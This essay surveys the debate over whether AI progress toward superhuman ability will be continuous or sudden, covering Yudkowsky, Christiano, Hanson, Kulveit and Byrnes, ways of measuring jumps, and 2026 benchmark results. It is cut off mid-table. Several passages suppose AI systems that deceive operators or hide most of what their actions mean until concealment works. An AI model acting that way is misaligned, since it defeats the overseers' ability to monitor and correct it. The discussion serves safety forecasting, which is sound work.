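# Why the disagreement over continuous or sudden AI progress persists

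## What counts as a jump

Some researchers (the continuity side) expect AI to reach and pass human ability along a curve suggested by earlier progress, while others (the discontinuity side) expect a sudden leap. The usual labels for these views are "continuous" and "discontinuous", and part of the disagreement is over those words. In December 2026, for example, Lifland (2026) noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that an unreleased Anthropic model had scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, while the best public model had scored 179.4, and called this about the same jump as the one between two earlier models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A reader replied that the score was on trend. Both were right, since the 6.9-point gap was large but also roughly what the pace of the preceding months would have produced.

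Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, repeatedly found it hard to tell in conversation what the other person thought would follow from a "fast" or "slow" takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *takes on takeoff*, Gao proposes listing everything that people care about in a jump. The list includes whether safety techniques that work before the jump might stop working after it, whether little time might separate a first alarming incident from a catastrophe, and whether each new system will be only slightly stronger than the last, as schemes in which one AI supervises the next require. Two people can then compare their expectations item by item without relying on either label.

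### Steps and steep slopes

The Heaviside step function, an exact mathematical version of a jump, equals 0 before a certain time and 1 from then on, with nothing in between. In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit contrasts it with a very steep curve, which looks similar from a distance but has intermediate values. In the case of AI, each intermediate value is a system that somebody could study, such as one that tries to deceive its operators and is bad at it. Kulveit imagines a laboratory that keeps testing a model for deception while training it. If the change is continuous, the laboratory sees clumsy attempts before skilled ones and can stop, but if it is a true step, the last test before it looks like all the earlier ones.

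A commenter asked Kulveit whether the distinction matters in practice, giving the example of a training algorithm that takes a model from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours. Progress would be continuous, but people would get little use out of the intermediate systems. Kulveit replied that an algorithm that learns so fast would probably have forerunners that already learned and generalised well, so the world would no longer look like today's. Kulveit added that a developer who controls the training run could halt it partway, which would be impossible with a true discontinuity. The commenter was not persuaded, and doubted that even two years of continuous progress would help, because hard safety problems would take longer to solve and competition would rule out a pause, but thought that thirty years would be very different.

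Another commenter said that continuous progress is effectively sudden if it is over before anyone can notice, decide and act. I think this is the most useful version of the distinction.

 

This definition makes the answer depend on how quickly laboratories and governments respond, as well as on the curve. Two people who agree on every future test score can still disagree about whether there will be a jump if one expects institutions to respond faster than the other does.

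The data could hardly settle the mathematical question anyway, because progress shows up only when models are released. A smooth rise that began and ended between two releases would look exactly like a step. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) set successive records on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The records came 53 days apart on average.

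Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on the horizontal axis. Kulveit points out that the leap in computer Go from DeepMind's programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero looks much less pronounced when plotted against learning effort instead of calendar time. One commenter gives an example of the opposite, an AI that starts to improve itself on a fixed supply of computing power. Its ability would rise vertically when plotted against computing power, but might rise only gradually when plotted against time.

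### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that has catalogued abrupt advances in older technologies, sets the question of shape aside and asks about size:

years of progress = (new value − previous best) ÷ (earlier yearly rate)

The size of a jump can be measured as the number of years the previous rate of progress would have needed to produce the same advance. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts looked for advances worth at least ten years. To find how far ahead of the trend an advance came, one also subtracts the years since the previous record, because the trend would have produced that much progress anyway.

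Take a quantity that doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, and then goes to 64 in the next year instead of 32. The advance is 48 units. Its size in years depends on how one states the earlier rate:

| Scale | Earlier rate | The advance from 16 to 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of four years | 3.75 units a year | 12.8 years |
| Linear, last year only | 8 units a year | 6 years |
| Logarithmic | 1 doubling a year | 2 years |

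With a threshold of ten years, this is a jump in the top row but only two years of progress in one in the bottom row. The logarithmic scale is clearly the better choice here, because even if the quantity had gone to 32, exactly as its history suggested, the four-year average would have given 4.3 years of progress in a single year. A good scale puts the earlier points on a straight line, so that ordinary years don't look extraordinary. That rule works when there are plenty of earlier points. With three or four, a line and an exponential may fit about equally well, and each side can pick the one it likes.

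Analysts already apply this kind of measure to AI. *AI Radar #31*, a newsletter issue, quotes Epoch AI's finding that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of past trends at developing software exploits. Epoch was less sure about the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities, because Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find security flaws with the model, likely came with a surge in spending. Higher spending can make the number of flaws found jump even if the model is no better. A figure in years therefore means little unless it is clear which quantity it describes.

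### From inputs to effects

AI progress passes through several stages. The inputs are money, researchers and compute (the amount of calculation that goes into a model). They produce technology, meaning algorithms and trained models. Technology gives cognitive ability, which affects the world once people or the systems themselves use it. If each stage is a smooth function of the one before, the slope of the whole chain is the product of the slopes of its links. One very steep link can therefore make the effects look sudden, and a flat one can hide an earlier leap.

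Gao grants that steady growth in compute or investment can produce a sudden rise in some downstream measure, such as accuracy on a task, and suggests that probably nobody disputes this. For example, suppose a task has 20 steps and all of them must go right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. As its per-step reliability gradually rises to 95% and then 98%, its completion rate rises to 36% and then 67%.

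In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued at length about the later links. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known advocate of a sudden takeoff, wrote a running commentary on *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and the two then discussed it. In the transcript, Christiano argues that before an incredibly intelligent AI there will probably be a slightly worse one, and that the slightly worse one would already transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky accepts the first claim, and says that some step of any process is always continuous on some level. He rejects the second: "The real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways."

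His reasons concern two links, one between technology and ability and the other between ability and effects. For the first, he argues that a system with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the final system's intelligence. AlphaGo, in his account, added little to the AI technology of its day but still broke the trend in Go performance. For the second, he imagines an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators and does nothing because it expects to be caught. With five more percentage points of skill, it could hide everything, so it would act and have a very large effect.

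Yudkowsky's own examples also include cases where a jump in capability doesn't produce a jump in impact. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was the first version good enough to start replacing other methods. He wrote that neither version had much effect on the world by 2021, because science was no longer the slow part. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day barely speeds up its release when approval takes months.

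His example of a steep link is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. He says that an almost critical pile did exist before the critical one, an hour earlier. Whether a chain reaction grows or dies out depends on the multiplication factor *k*, the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. At *k* = 0.999, a chain that starts with one neutron produces an average of 1,000 neutrons, counting the first, before it dies out. The builders control *k*, and raising it by 0.2%, to 1.001, makes the chain grow. After 10,000 generations, a population that started at one million neutrons will have shrunk to about 45 at *k* = 0.999 and grown to about 22 billion at *k* = 1.001.

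Whether the pile "jumped" depends on what one plots, because neutron output jumped but *k* did not. In a pile below the critical point with a steady source of neutrons, the output is proportional to 1/(1 − *k*), so its inverse falls in a straight line as *k* rises and reaches zero at exactly *k* = 1. Anyone who knows the theory can therefore predict the threshold, which supports the continuity side. For AI, nobody has shown which quantity corresponds to *k*. In the comments on *Continuity Assumptions*, one reader describes Yudkowsky's position as being that people will be able to draw some smooth curve after the fact, but it will not be the curve with the most practical impact, and nobody can pick it out beforehand. Kulveit replied that he expects some curves to jump, but mostly ones that no one cares about, so the disagreement is about whether the curves that matter will jump.

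Christiano's own definition uses the last link in the chain, world output. He calls takeoff slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3% annual growth, output doubles in 23 years; doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth. Yudkowsky predicts that no such four-year interval will come first. He expects regulation and slow adoption to keep output near its usual path until an AI abruptly ends the world. The two men therefore make different predictions under this definition, but it can't serve as a warning, because on Yudkowsky's account the economic figures would look normal right up to the end.

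### Measures that people are trying to improve

Christiano claims continuity only for what people are optimising. In the passages he and Yudkowsky discuss, he argues that evolution changes continuously on the narrow measure it optimises but can change extremely fast on others. Features of human technology that nobody is working on also change rapidly all the time. He argues that people who build AI will be trying to make it useful, so its usefulness is much more likely to improve steadily.

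Competition makes this plausible. When many groups are trying to improve the same measure, someone makes each improvement soon after it becomes feasible, so a new record exceeds the last by only the newest improvement. If nobody is watching a measure, possible improvements can accumulate and then arrive all at once as a by-product of other work. The restriction also lets Christiano answer the favourite counterexample, the gulf between chimpanzees and humans, because evolution was not selecting for the ability to build a civilisation. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance. He complains that Christiano notes that circumstances were different for evolution and then assumes smooth progress by default, without deriving the curve that AI should follow.

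The restriction can make the claim too easy to defend, because after any jump a defender may say that nobody had really been working on the measure that jumped. Programmers had tried to write strong Go programs for decades before AlphaGo. A defender could fairly reply that they were few and that DeepMind had far more money, but this changes the condition from "people are working on it" to "enough people are working on it, and their resources have not just shot up", without specifying how many people are enough. The claim has real content only if its defender names the measure, and the effort behind it, before the result comes in. The revenue of AI companies would qualify, as would a benchmark with a large prize.

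Even when its defender applies it honestly, the restriction excludes many of the abilities that worry safety researchers, because developers are not trying to raise them. Developers try to suppress some of them, such as the ability to conceal actions from an operator. A person could accept Christiano's claim in full, expect usefulness to climb steadily for years, and still expect concealment to arrive abruptly. Few people seem to hold that mixed view. Kulveit observes that assumptions about continuity in different dimensions are independent in principle but strongly correlated in practice.

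### Two results from 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tests an AI in interactive environments with no stated rules or goal, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave OpenAI's new model a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and lets it carry notes forward. The same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with an adapter made for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup, an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets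 Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

This looks like as clear a jump as any, but AI Impacts' formula can't measure it, because the formula divides by the earlier rate of progress and the test has no results from before March. Any new test made of tasks that people can do and models can't will start with model scores near zero. If we take March to September as the trend, when scores rose 10 to 12 points a month, the standard score in November falls below it. That score rose 7.6 points in more than two months, a gain that would have taken about three weeks at the earlier rate. The 100% score that made headlines was 0.1 points above September's best.

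Scores also rose gradually rather than in a single step. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, between the launch and the September result, and the model easily led the test, according to the newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Still, scores went from the bottom of the scale to 62.7% in about half a year, and someone who defines a jump by the time institutions need to react could well call that a jump.

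Changing the harness affected the score about as much as those months did. Percentages compress differences near 0 and 100, so it helps to compare the changes in log-odds, here the natural logarithm of the score divided by (100% minus the score). If the March score was 1%, the rise to 62.7% is a change of 5.1 units, or more if the March score was lower. Switching the same model from the standard harness to OpenAI's is a change of 6.4 units.

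The Epoch index has what ARC-AGI-3 lacks, a long record. Epoch AI finds that its frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. For a sense of scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, stands at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 against a previous high of 169, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported. Epoch's trend line, which uses data from before GPT-6 Astra, stands at 167.7 on 5 November and 168.0 on 12 November, so at about 167.9 on the day of release. The excess follows:

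174 − 167.9 = 6.1 points

6.1 ÷ 14 = 0.44 years, or about 5 months

At its usual pace, the frontier would have reached 174 in mid-April 2027, so the score came about five months early, far less than ten years. The score is also close to the upper limit of Epoch's normal range, since the 90% prediction interval for a new record on the date of this score ended at 173.9. Bogaart and colleagues call the score notable but add that it is just one data point.

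The five-month excess is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed GPT-6 Astra at 166 in mid-September, but by November the score was 169. A new scoring method explains some of the change, though it moved scores by only about 1 point on average. Three points equal two and a half months of progress, which is half of the excess.

The choice of earlier trend creates a much larger uncertainty. Before reasoning models, the index rose by only 6 points a year. Extending that older line to November 2026 gives about 146, which puts Fable 5.2 more than four years ahead of it. No single model produced that whole gap. OpenAI's o1-mini, the first record-setting reasoning model, was 4 points above the old line in September 2024, which is about seven or eight months ahead at the old rate and still inside the 90% interval. After that the index rose faster, and the gap widened with each release.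 The formula doesn't specify how far back the "earlier" trend goes, so someone on the continuity side can call this an acceleration, while someone on the other side can call it a break in 2024 that the new trend line now hides.

Nearly every laboratory works to raise the scores that go into the index, so it fits Christiano's restriction well, and it moved as he would predict. It is less clear whether ARC-AGI-3 fits. The test had prize money and many contestants (Tufa Labs won this year's competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal), but the effort began only when the test appeared, and one would expect scores to rise fast when people first turn to a neglected problem. Nobody seems to have said in March how much effort would be enough for the claim to apply.

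Both results are smaller further down the chain. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that Fable 5.2 would not be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and that the difference would show on long, difficult or very complex tasks.

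## Whether intelligence has a single core

How far an AI's abilities can jump ahead of its underlying technology depends partly on what intelligence is made of. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI that ends the world may be "the first thing that ate the real core of generality". This core is a supposed compact mechanism that would make any system that has it competent across many unrelated domains. Christiano called this kind of model bonkers and said he would love to bet against it. He noted that the bet would be awkward because, on Yudkowsky's view, the world would end soon after anyone found the core.

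Yudkowsky's main evidence is people, whose brains evolved to chip handaxes and outwit rivals but turned out to be good enough for nuclear engineering. He made the same point to Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, saying that humans have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but design cars without a "Car Design Cortex". He also told Ngo that nobody could build a system that drives red cars very well but lacks the basic ability to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. He thinks many tasks that look unrelated, such as proving theorems and manipulating people, are closer to each other than they seem.

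Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He thinks that large language models (LLMs), the basis of today's leading AI systems, don't have it. He uses industrial design to show how radical this idea is. Economists tend to expect that people will have to do research and development to adapt AI to such work, while many AI researchers expect other AIs to do it. Byrnes expects that no such research will be needed, and he compares AI to people. The world already contains 8 billion copies of roughly one brain design, and a copy that wants to take up industrial design simply learns it.

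*General intelligence*, a wiki entry written from the core side, argues that tasks that differ on the surface share subproblems, and that a general mind is good at those subproblems. Its example, which it admits is oversimplified, is an ancient Greek who knows nothing about brains and sees hardly anything in common between captaining a ship and working metal. But both require long plans made of practised chunks, and both require a person to correct movements while making them. A brain that gets better at those two things gets better at both trades, and at fighting with a spear as well.

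### Many parts instead

Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky on this from 2008, thinks that "the key to smarts is having many not-fully-general tools". In *Irreducible Detail* he compares intelligence to codebreaking. There is probably no general way to break all codes, so a good codebreaker knows many specific things about codes and their weaknesses. Brains and ordinary software, he argues, are both smart because they contain many powerful modules and use several of them for each task. The architecture that organises the modules makes some difference, but usually less than having more and better modules. This is his main reason for doubting that a small project could suddenly overtake the world.

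The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, in an essay for the website Edge, proposed an "iron law" under which any program that makes a mind intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. If he is right, there is no master algorithm to discover, and intelligence grows only as different programs accumulate.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, applied a similar idea to advanced AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described a growing collection of AI services, each built for a bounded task, including some that develop new services. Together, the services could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could, although no single service would be general. Progress could be very fast because the services would speed up the development of more services, but each addition would be a small part of the total.

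Christiano can accept that some systems are universal, meaning they could learn almost anything given enough time, without expecting universality to arrive suddenly. In his view, if universality helps a lot, designers will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it, so it will appear early, in machines much weaker than people, and improve gradually. In 2018 he thought researchers could already build universal systems if they tried, but didn't because the results would be extremely slow.

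### From a core to a jump

A core doesn't imply a jump by itself. The argument needs four premises:

1. A core exists, so one mechanism can do much of the mental work in many unrelated domains.
2. The core is compact, so a small group could find it, or find its missing piece, in a short time.
3. A partial version of the core is worth little.
4. Nobody builds and sells near versions first.

If all four hold, the first system with a complete core will be far more capable than anything before it, and people will have had little warning from the products on the market.

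Hanson and Tooby both object to the idea that intelligence has a core. A well-equipped workshop can repair nearly anything without a universal repair tool, and a mind might be general in the same way. Defenders of a core reply that humans handle tasks evolution never prepared them for, so whatever they use must be general at some depth. This is a good reply to Tooby, whose law makes it hard to see how the same brains could manage both farming and physics. It works less well against the workshop analogy, because tools can also be useful for jobs their makers never thought of. *General intelligence* refers only to "some set" of new algorithms, improvements to old ones and bigger brains, and says that nobody knows how many of these there are. The comparison with chimpanzees therefore supports shared machinery, but not necessarily a single piece of it.

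One objection to compactness is that most of the value may lie in the detail. Hanson expects intelligence to come from accumulating many expensive parts, so a team that finds one more gains only a small advantage. Yudkowsky answered, in a later conversation with Ngo, that "The human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple." He means that the structure that explains why a big system works can be much smaller than the system, and a simple structure can apply very widely.

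LLMs seem to support both Yudkowsky and Hanson on this question. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the predictions the two made between 2008 and 2013, finds that Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc, a project in which people enter facts about the world by hand. Hanson had thought it promising, while Yudkowsky had called nearly all of it bogus. Modern systems learn without a hand-built store of facts, mostly using one type of neural network, the transformer. But the review also finds Hanson right that vast computing resources would matter more than Yudkowsky thought. Yudkowsky had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a human's. LLMs learn an enormous amount through a compact procedure, so whether this counts as a core depends on whether a person means the procedure or what it learns. A sudden jump in progress would require the procedure to be the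 part still missing.

### Whether half a core is worth anything

Christiano's account of early, weak universality is an objection to the premise that a partial core is worth little. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* defends the most extreme form of that premise, arguing that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, and that no system without it has truly transformative abilities. But a binary property can make little difference to usefulness when it first appears. Conway's Game of Life, a simple set of rules for switching squares on a grid on and off, can in principle carry out any computation, but it is impractical for everyday computing. *General intelligence* also treats a mind that is weaker than a human's but still highly general as a real possibility, so even people who believe in a core needn't believe that it comes all at once.

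Yudkowsky found it "very plausibly true" that generality would first appear in something less sophisticated than a human brain, but he denied that much follows from this. The developers might give their exciting new system 100 times more compute. The system might also already write code and do precise arithmetic, which our ancestors couldn't do when they began to think deeply, and it might think much faster than they did and have access to its own code. A weak core combined with many strong skills could make a formidable system. This is a serious answer, although it attributes the jump to the combination rather than to the core itself.

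Byrnes has a more specific reason to think that half a core would be nearly worthless. LLMs learn mainly by imitating human text, which makes them useful early. He expects a system with a real core to learn more as DeepMind's AlphaZero did, by working things out from scratch. Such a system would be useless for most of its development and would attract little attention or money until it could do things LLMs can't. He thinks any obstacle that could stop it short of superintelligence would already have stopped it from mastering language and doing useful intellectual work. He therefore guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate the first impressive version from one far beyond human ability. In the *AI 2027* scenario, which builds on LLMs, the same gap takes millions of person-years.

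One reply is that speed, scale and easy copying could compensate for a half-finished core and make it useful well before it reached human level. Byrnes answers that progress can be gradual only if some bottleneck takes a long time to remove. At least one ingredient would have to be that bottleneck, and he doesn't see which one would hold back a system that was already impressive. His challenge is fair, but failing to think of a bottleneck is weak evidence that there isn't one when nobody has built the system. The first people to work on self-driving cars probably couldn't have listed everything that would delay them either.

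LLM progress so far looks more like Christiano's account. The models' generality arrived in a weak form, people found it useful anyway, and it improved from one release to the next. Yudkowsky himself told Ngo that the shallow pattern learning of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. But this progress counts against the premise only if LLMs have the relevant sort of generality, and Byrnes thinks they don't.

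### Who builds the near versions

Christiano also expects a market for whatever comes just before the decisive system. If somebody can raise a sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody else could have raised half as much, trained an AI that could merely transform the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Yudkowsky replied that investors often concentrate their money in the wrong place. The Wright brothers spent a tiny amount compared with what the world spent on vehicles, and no other medium-sized team with corporate backing was building a system like AlphaGo. Investors could put trillions into AI while the decisive prototype is "off to one side".

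Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to a clear disagreement when Yudkowsky imagined an AI that starts working only once somebody tells its builders about batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but he doubted that it happens to the best system in the world, because the leading groups have already made the easy improvements.

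Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential, but he gives a few examples of good ideas that sat unused for years, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize. It was solved in November 2026 with the help of AI, but it had resisted mathematicians for more than 160 years, which shows that a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick discovery. The example is less informative about near versions, because a slightly worse AI can still have many customers, whereas a proof with a gap in it wins no prize.

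That difference explains why so much rests on the value of a partial core. Suppose a core has ten parts, and researchers add them one at a time:

| Parts in place | Value if every part adds the same amount | Value if each missing part divides it by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 1% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

In the middle column, the last part adds a ninth to the system's value. The core exists and may be very compact, but completing it is a minor event, and somebody would probably have already sold the valuable nine-part system. In the right-hand column, the last part multiplies the value by ten, and the eight-part system may never have found a buyer. The core's compactness determines how long the stage in each row lasts. The world has a year to get used to the 10% system if researchers find one part a year, but only a week if they find one a week.

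Someone could agree with Hanson that intelligence has no single core and still expect a sudden jump, if the parts are useless until nearly all of them are in place. A rocket has thousands of parts, for example, and one missing valve can keep it on the ground. Someone who believes in a core can also expect gradual progress, unless a slightly weaker but still valuable version is feasible for years and nobody tries to build it. That is roughly what Christiano thinks happened with Go before AlphaGo.

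### What test scores reveal about a core

Researchers have at least some data on whether abilities go together, but the Epoch Capabilities Index can't settle the question because its method assumes a single underlying ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. Each model gets one number for ability and each benchmark gets one for difficulty, fitted to reproduce the observed scores as closely as possible. The index would give every model a single number even if abilities were only loosely related. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that the size of the steps on such a scale depends on modelling assumptions. The same is true of IQ, where going from 140 to 150 is not necessarily the same improvement as going from 150 to 160.

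Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank AI models, with at least five models in common between any two benchmarks. The median rank correlation between pairs was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Squared, these last two figures mean that one ranking accounts for about 62% of the variation in the other within categories and 46% across them.

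Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted combination of scores, or component, that captures the most variation between models, then finds further components uncorrelated with the first. Random data also produces a few components by chance, so Epoch compared its results with those from random data of the same shape. One component was far larger than chance would produce, a second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. Models that scored high on the second component were good at agentic tasks, in which an AI carries out a series of actions, but bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics. Epoch called this component "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

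This is strong evidence that models good at one thing tend to be good at others. It is much weaker evidence of a core, because shared resources can produce the same pattern. Imagine two skills with no mechanism in common, both of which improve when a developer spends more. If *V* is the variation in scores that comes from spending and *U* is the variation peculiar to each skill, the correlation between them is:

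correlation = *V* ÷ (*V* + *U*)

If spending causes three times as much variance in benchmark scores as everything else, scores on two benchmarks can have a correlation of 0.75 even when the correlation is zero among models with equal budgets. Time has a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates some of the correlations. A better test for a single core would compare models of the same age and cost, but there are far fewer of those.

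Many small parts can also produce the correlations expected from a single factor. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this objection in 1916 to Charles Spearman, who had inferred a general factor of human intelligence from correlations between test scores. If there are 1,000 independent, equally important skills and each benchmark draws on 730 of them at random, any two benchmarks will share about 533 skills, and the correlation between them will be about 533 ÷ 730, or 0.73. Epoch's median correlation is also 0.73, so it could come from a mind built the way Hanson describes.

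A more basic problem is that factor analysis works only on differences. *General intelligence* illustrates this with pigeons. Someone who wants to build the first flying machine should ask how birds stay in the air at all. Measuring many pigeons and extracting a "Fly-Q" that predicts which ones turn fastest would help little, because all the pigeons can fly. Similarly, if every current model had a core of equal quality, or if none had one, the core would contribute nothing to the differences between them. To find a mechanism, researchers would have to change something inside one model and see which abilities change together.

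### Uneven abilities

The evidence against a single core is just as easy to overread. Models in 2026 are very uneven by human standards, as their near-zero first scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggested. In the month that AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, all six models in Hong's test fell short on Epoch's everyday work, though these may not have been the same models, since laboratories keep some of their strongest systems to themselves. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which puts humans and AI models on one scale, reports the same unevenness. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single measure of difficulty suits both, and the analysis fits four separate skills instead of one.

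Few people who think intelligence has a single core expect a general system to be equally good at everything, so the uneven abilities of models don't contradict their view. Humans learn to walk far more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively the simpler problem, because evolution prepared them for walking. A compact learning mechanism would be similarly uneven if it had plenty of practice in mathematics and very little in unfamiliar games. Models also look uneven partly because they are compared with humans. Humans would look just as uneven on a list of tasks that are trivial for models and hard for people, such as recalling the details of thousands of programming libraries.

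Another explanation, from Yudkowsky, is that current models don't have the core yet. In 2021 he told Ngo that a shallow mind might prove the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory, by memorising huge numbers of patterns and searching very deeply, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as humans do. He also told Christiano that he would be only mildly surprised if, ten years later, AI had become a pretty big deal and the core still hadn't appeared. His view is consistent with both the proofs and the failures of 2026, so neither gives it much support.

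Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether the curves that relate a model's performance to its size would look distinctive when a system reached the core. Yudkowsky replied that the decisive technology might show no big jump on existing tasks at first, and then improve much faster on some that few people had been working on. In that case, benchmarks made of popular tasks could fail to show its arrival.

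## Few deep insights or many small improvements

A core of intelligence would be a single very large idea. AI progress could instead depend on a handful of large ideas that don't amount to a core, or on thousands of small ones. The size of the ideas matters because a large idea can put the only group that has it far ahead of its rivals, while a small one would give that group almost no advantage.

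Suppose that training an AI becomes 1,000 times more efficient over ten years. Gains like this multiply, so it makes sense to divide the credit by logarithms. A tenfold gain then counts as a third of the total, because 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. Very different sets of ideas can produce the same total:

| Where the 1,000-fold gain comes from | Largest single idea | Lead of a team that alone has it |
|---|---|---|
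| 100 equal ideas | 1.07-fold | 5 weeks |
| 3 equal ideas | 10-fold | 3 years 4 months |
| One large idea and 99 small ones | 100-fold | 6 years 8 months |

The lead is the time the whole field would need, at its average pace, to make the same gain.

Progress is also smoother when it comes from many small ideas. If ideas of equal size appear at random at a rate of 1,000 a year, the yearly number typically varies by about 3%. The variation rises to about a third at ten a year, and at three a decade, roughly three years in four have no new ideas.

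### Hanson and Yudkowsky on lumpiness

Robin Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when it arrives in a few big packages. In September 1998 he was already arguing on the Extropians mailing list that AI progress isn't lumpy. If half a dozen big insights accounted for most of it, he wrote, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Yudkowsky (1998) replied by citing a new genetics finding that challenged the view that evolution consists of many tiny mutations.

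Hanson's test now gives a mixed result. The transformer's basic design fits on a page or two, but understanding it isn't enough to train a leading model. Still, that description would have been very valuable to a competitor in 2016, the year before researchers published the design.

In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018), Hanson expects rapid change once AI can replace most workers, but across the world rather than inside one dominant system. The main reason he sees to expect one system to dominate is that AI progress might be unusually lumpy. He says research on innovation in general finds that most of the value comes from many small advances, with exceptions such as nuclear weapons.

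Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample, because DeepMind's Go program discarded everything people knew about Go and then played better than its predecessors. Hanson answered that one big advance, like one big earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how big such events usually are. He added that two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

Hanson also proposed a test based on citations. Most fields have nearly the same distribution of citations per paper once each count is divided by the field's average, so if machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated. He expected that they weren't. He later added that the test could fail if citations depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance, though he thought this unlikely. In that case, the top paper would get the same share of citations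 whether its idea produced a twofold gain or a 300-fold one.

Another of Yudkowsky's arguments doesn't require ideas to differ in size. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he returns to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in layers. Fermi calculated that the reactor would go critical between layers 56 and 57. The 57th layer was less than 2% of the reactor and much like the ones below it, but adding it took the reactor past the critical point.

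A jump of this kind requires a threshold, and the last piece needed to reach it can be large or small. The wiki entry *Missing gear for intelligence* describes Yudkowsky's writings as somewhat ambiguous about whether he expects one missing piece, although in places he clearly seems to expect a secret ingredient.

A small idea can cause a jump by crossing a threshold, but that doesn't establish how often this happens. Hanson's evidence is about the value of innovations, which already includes the effects of any thresholds that past technologies crossed. If the last small piece of a technology often brought an enormous payoff, the value of innovation should look more concentrated than he says it does. Rob Bensinger raised a different doubt in one of the 2021 discussions that included Ngo and Yudkowsky. He thought that whether some undiscovered algorithm could do science as well as people without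 much compute was a fact about the physical world, and he was confused about what the usual size of innovations had to do with it. One answer is that the usual size is evidence of how often people find such algorithms, and a forecaster who doesn't have the algorithm has little other evidence.

### Measuring ideas in compute

Researchers can now measure the size of some ideas more directly than by counting citations. They use the compute-equivalent gain:

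gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

A new method has a threefold gain in compute efficiency if the old one needs three times as much compute to reach the same performance.

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues used data on hundreds of language models to estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their statistical model assumed that efficiency grows steadily with time, which can suggest a steady stream of inventions. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for those inventions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

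They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They took a small modern transformer, swapped in an older version of one component, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Most of the gains were small:

| Newer component | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
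| Method of keeping signals in the network at a stable size | 1.87-fold |
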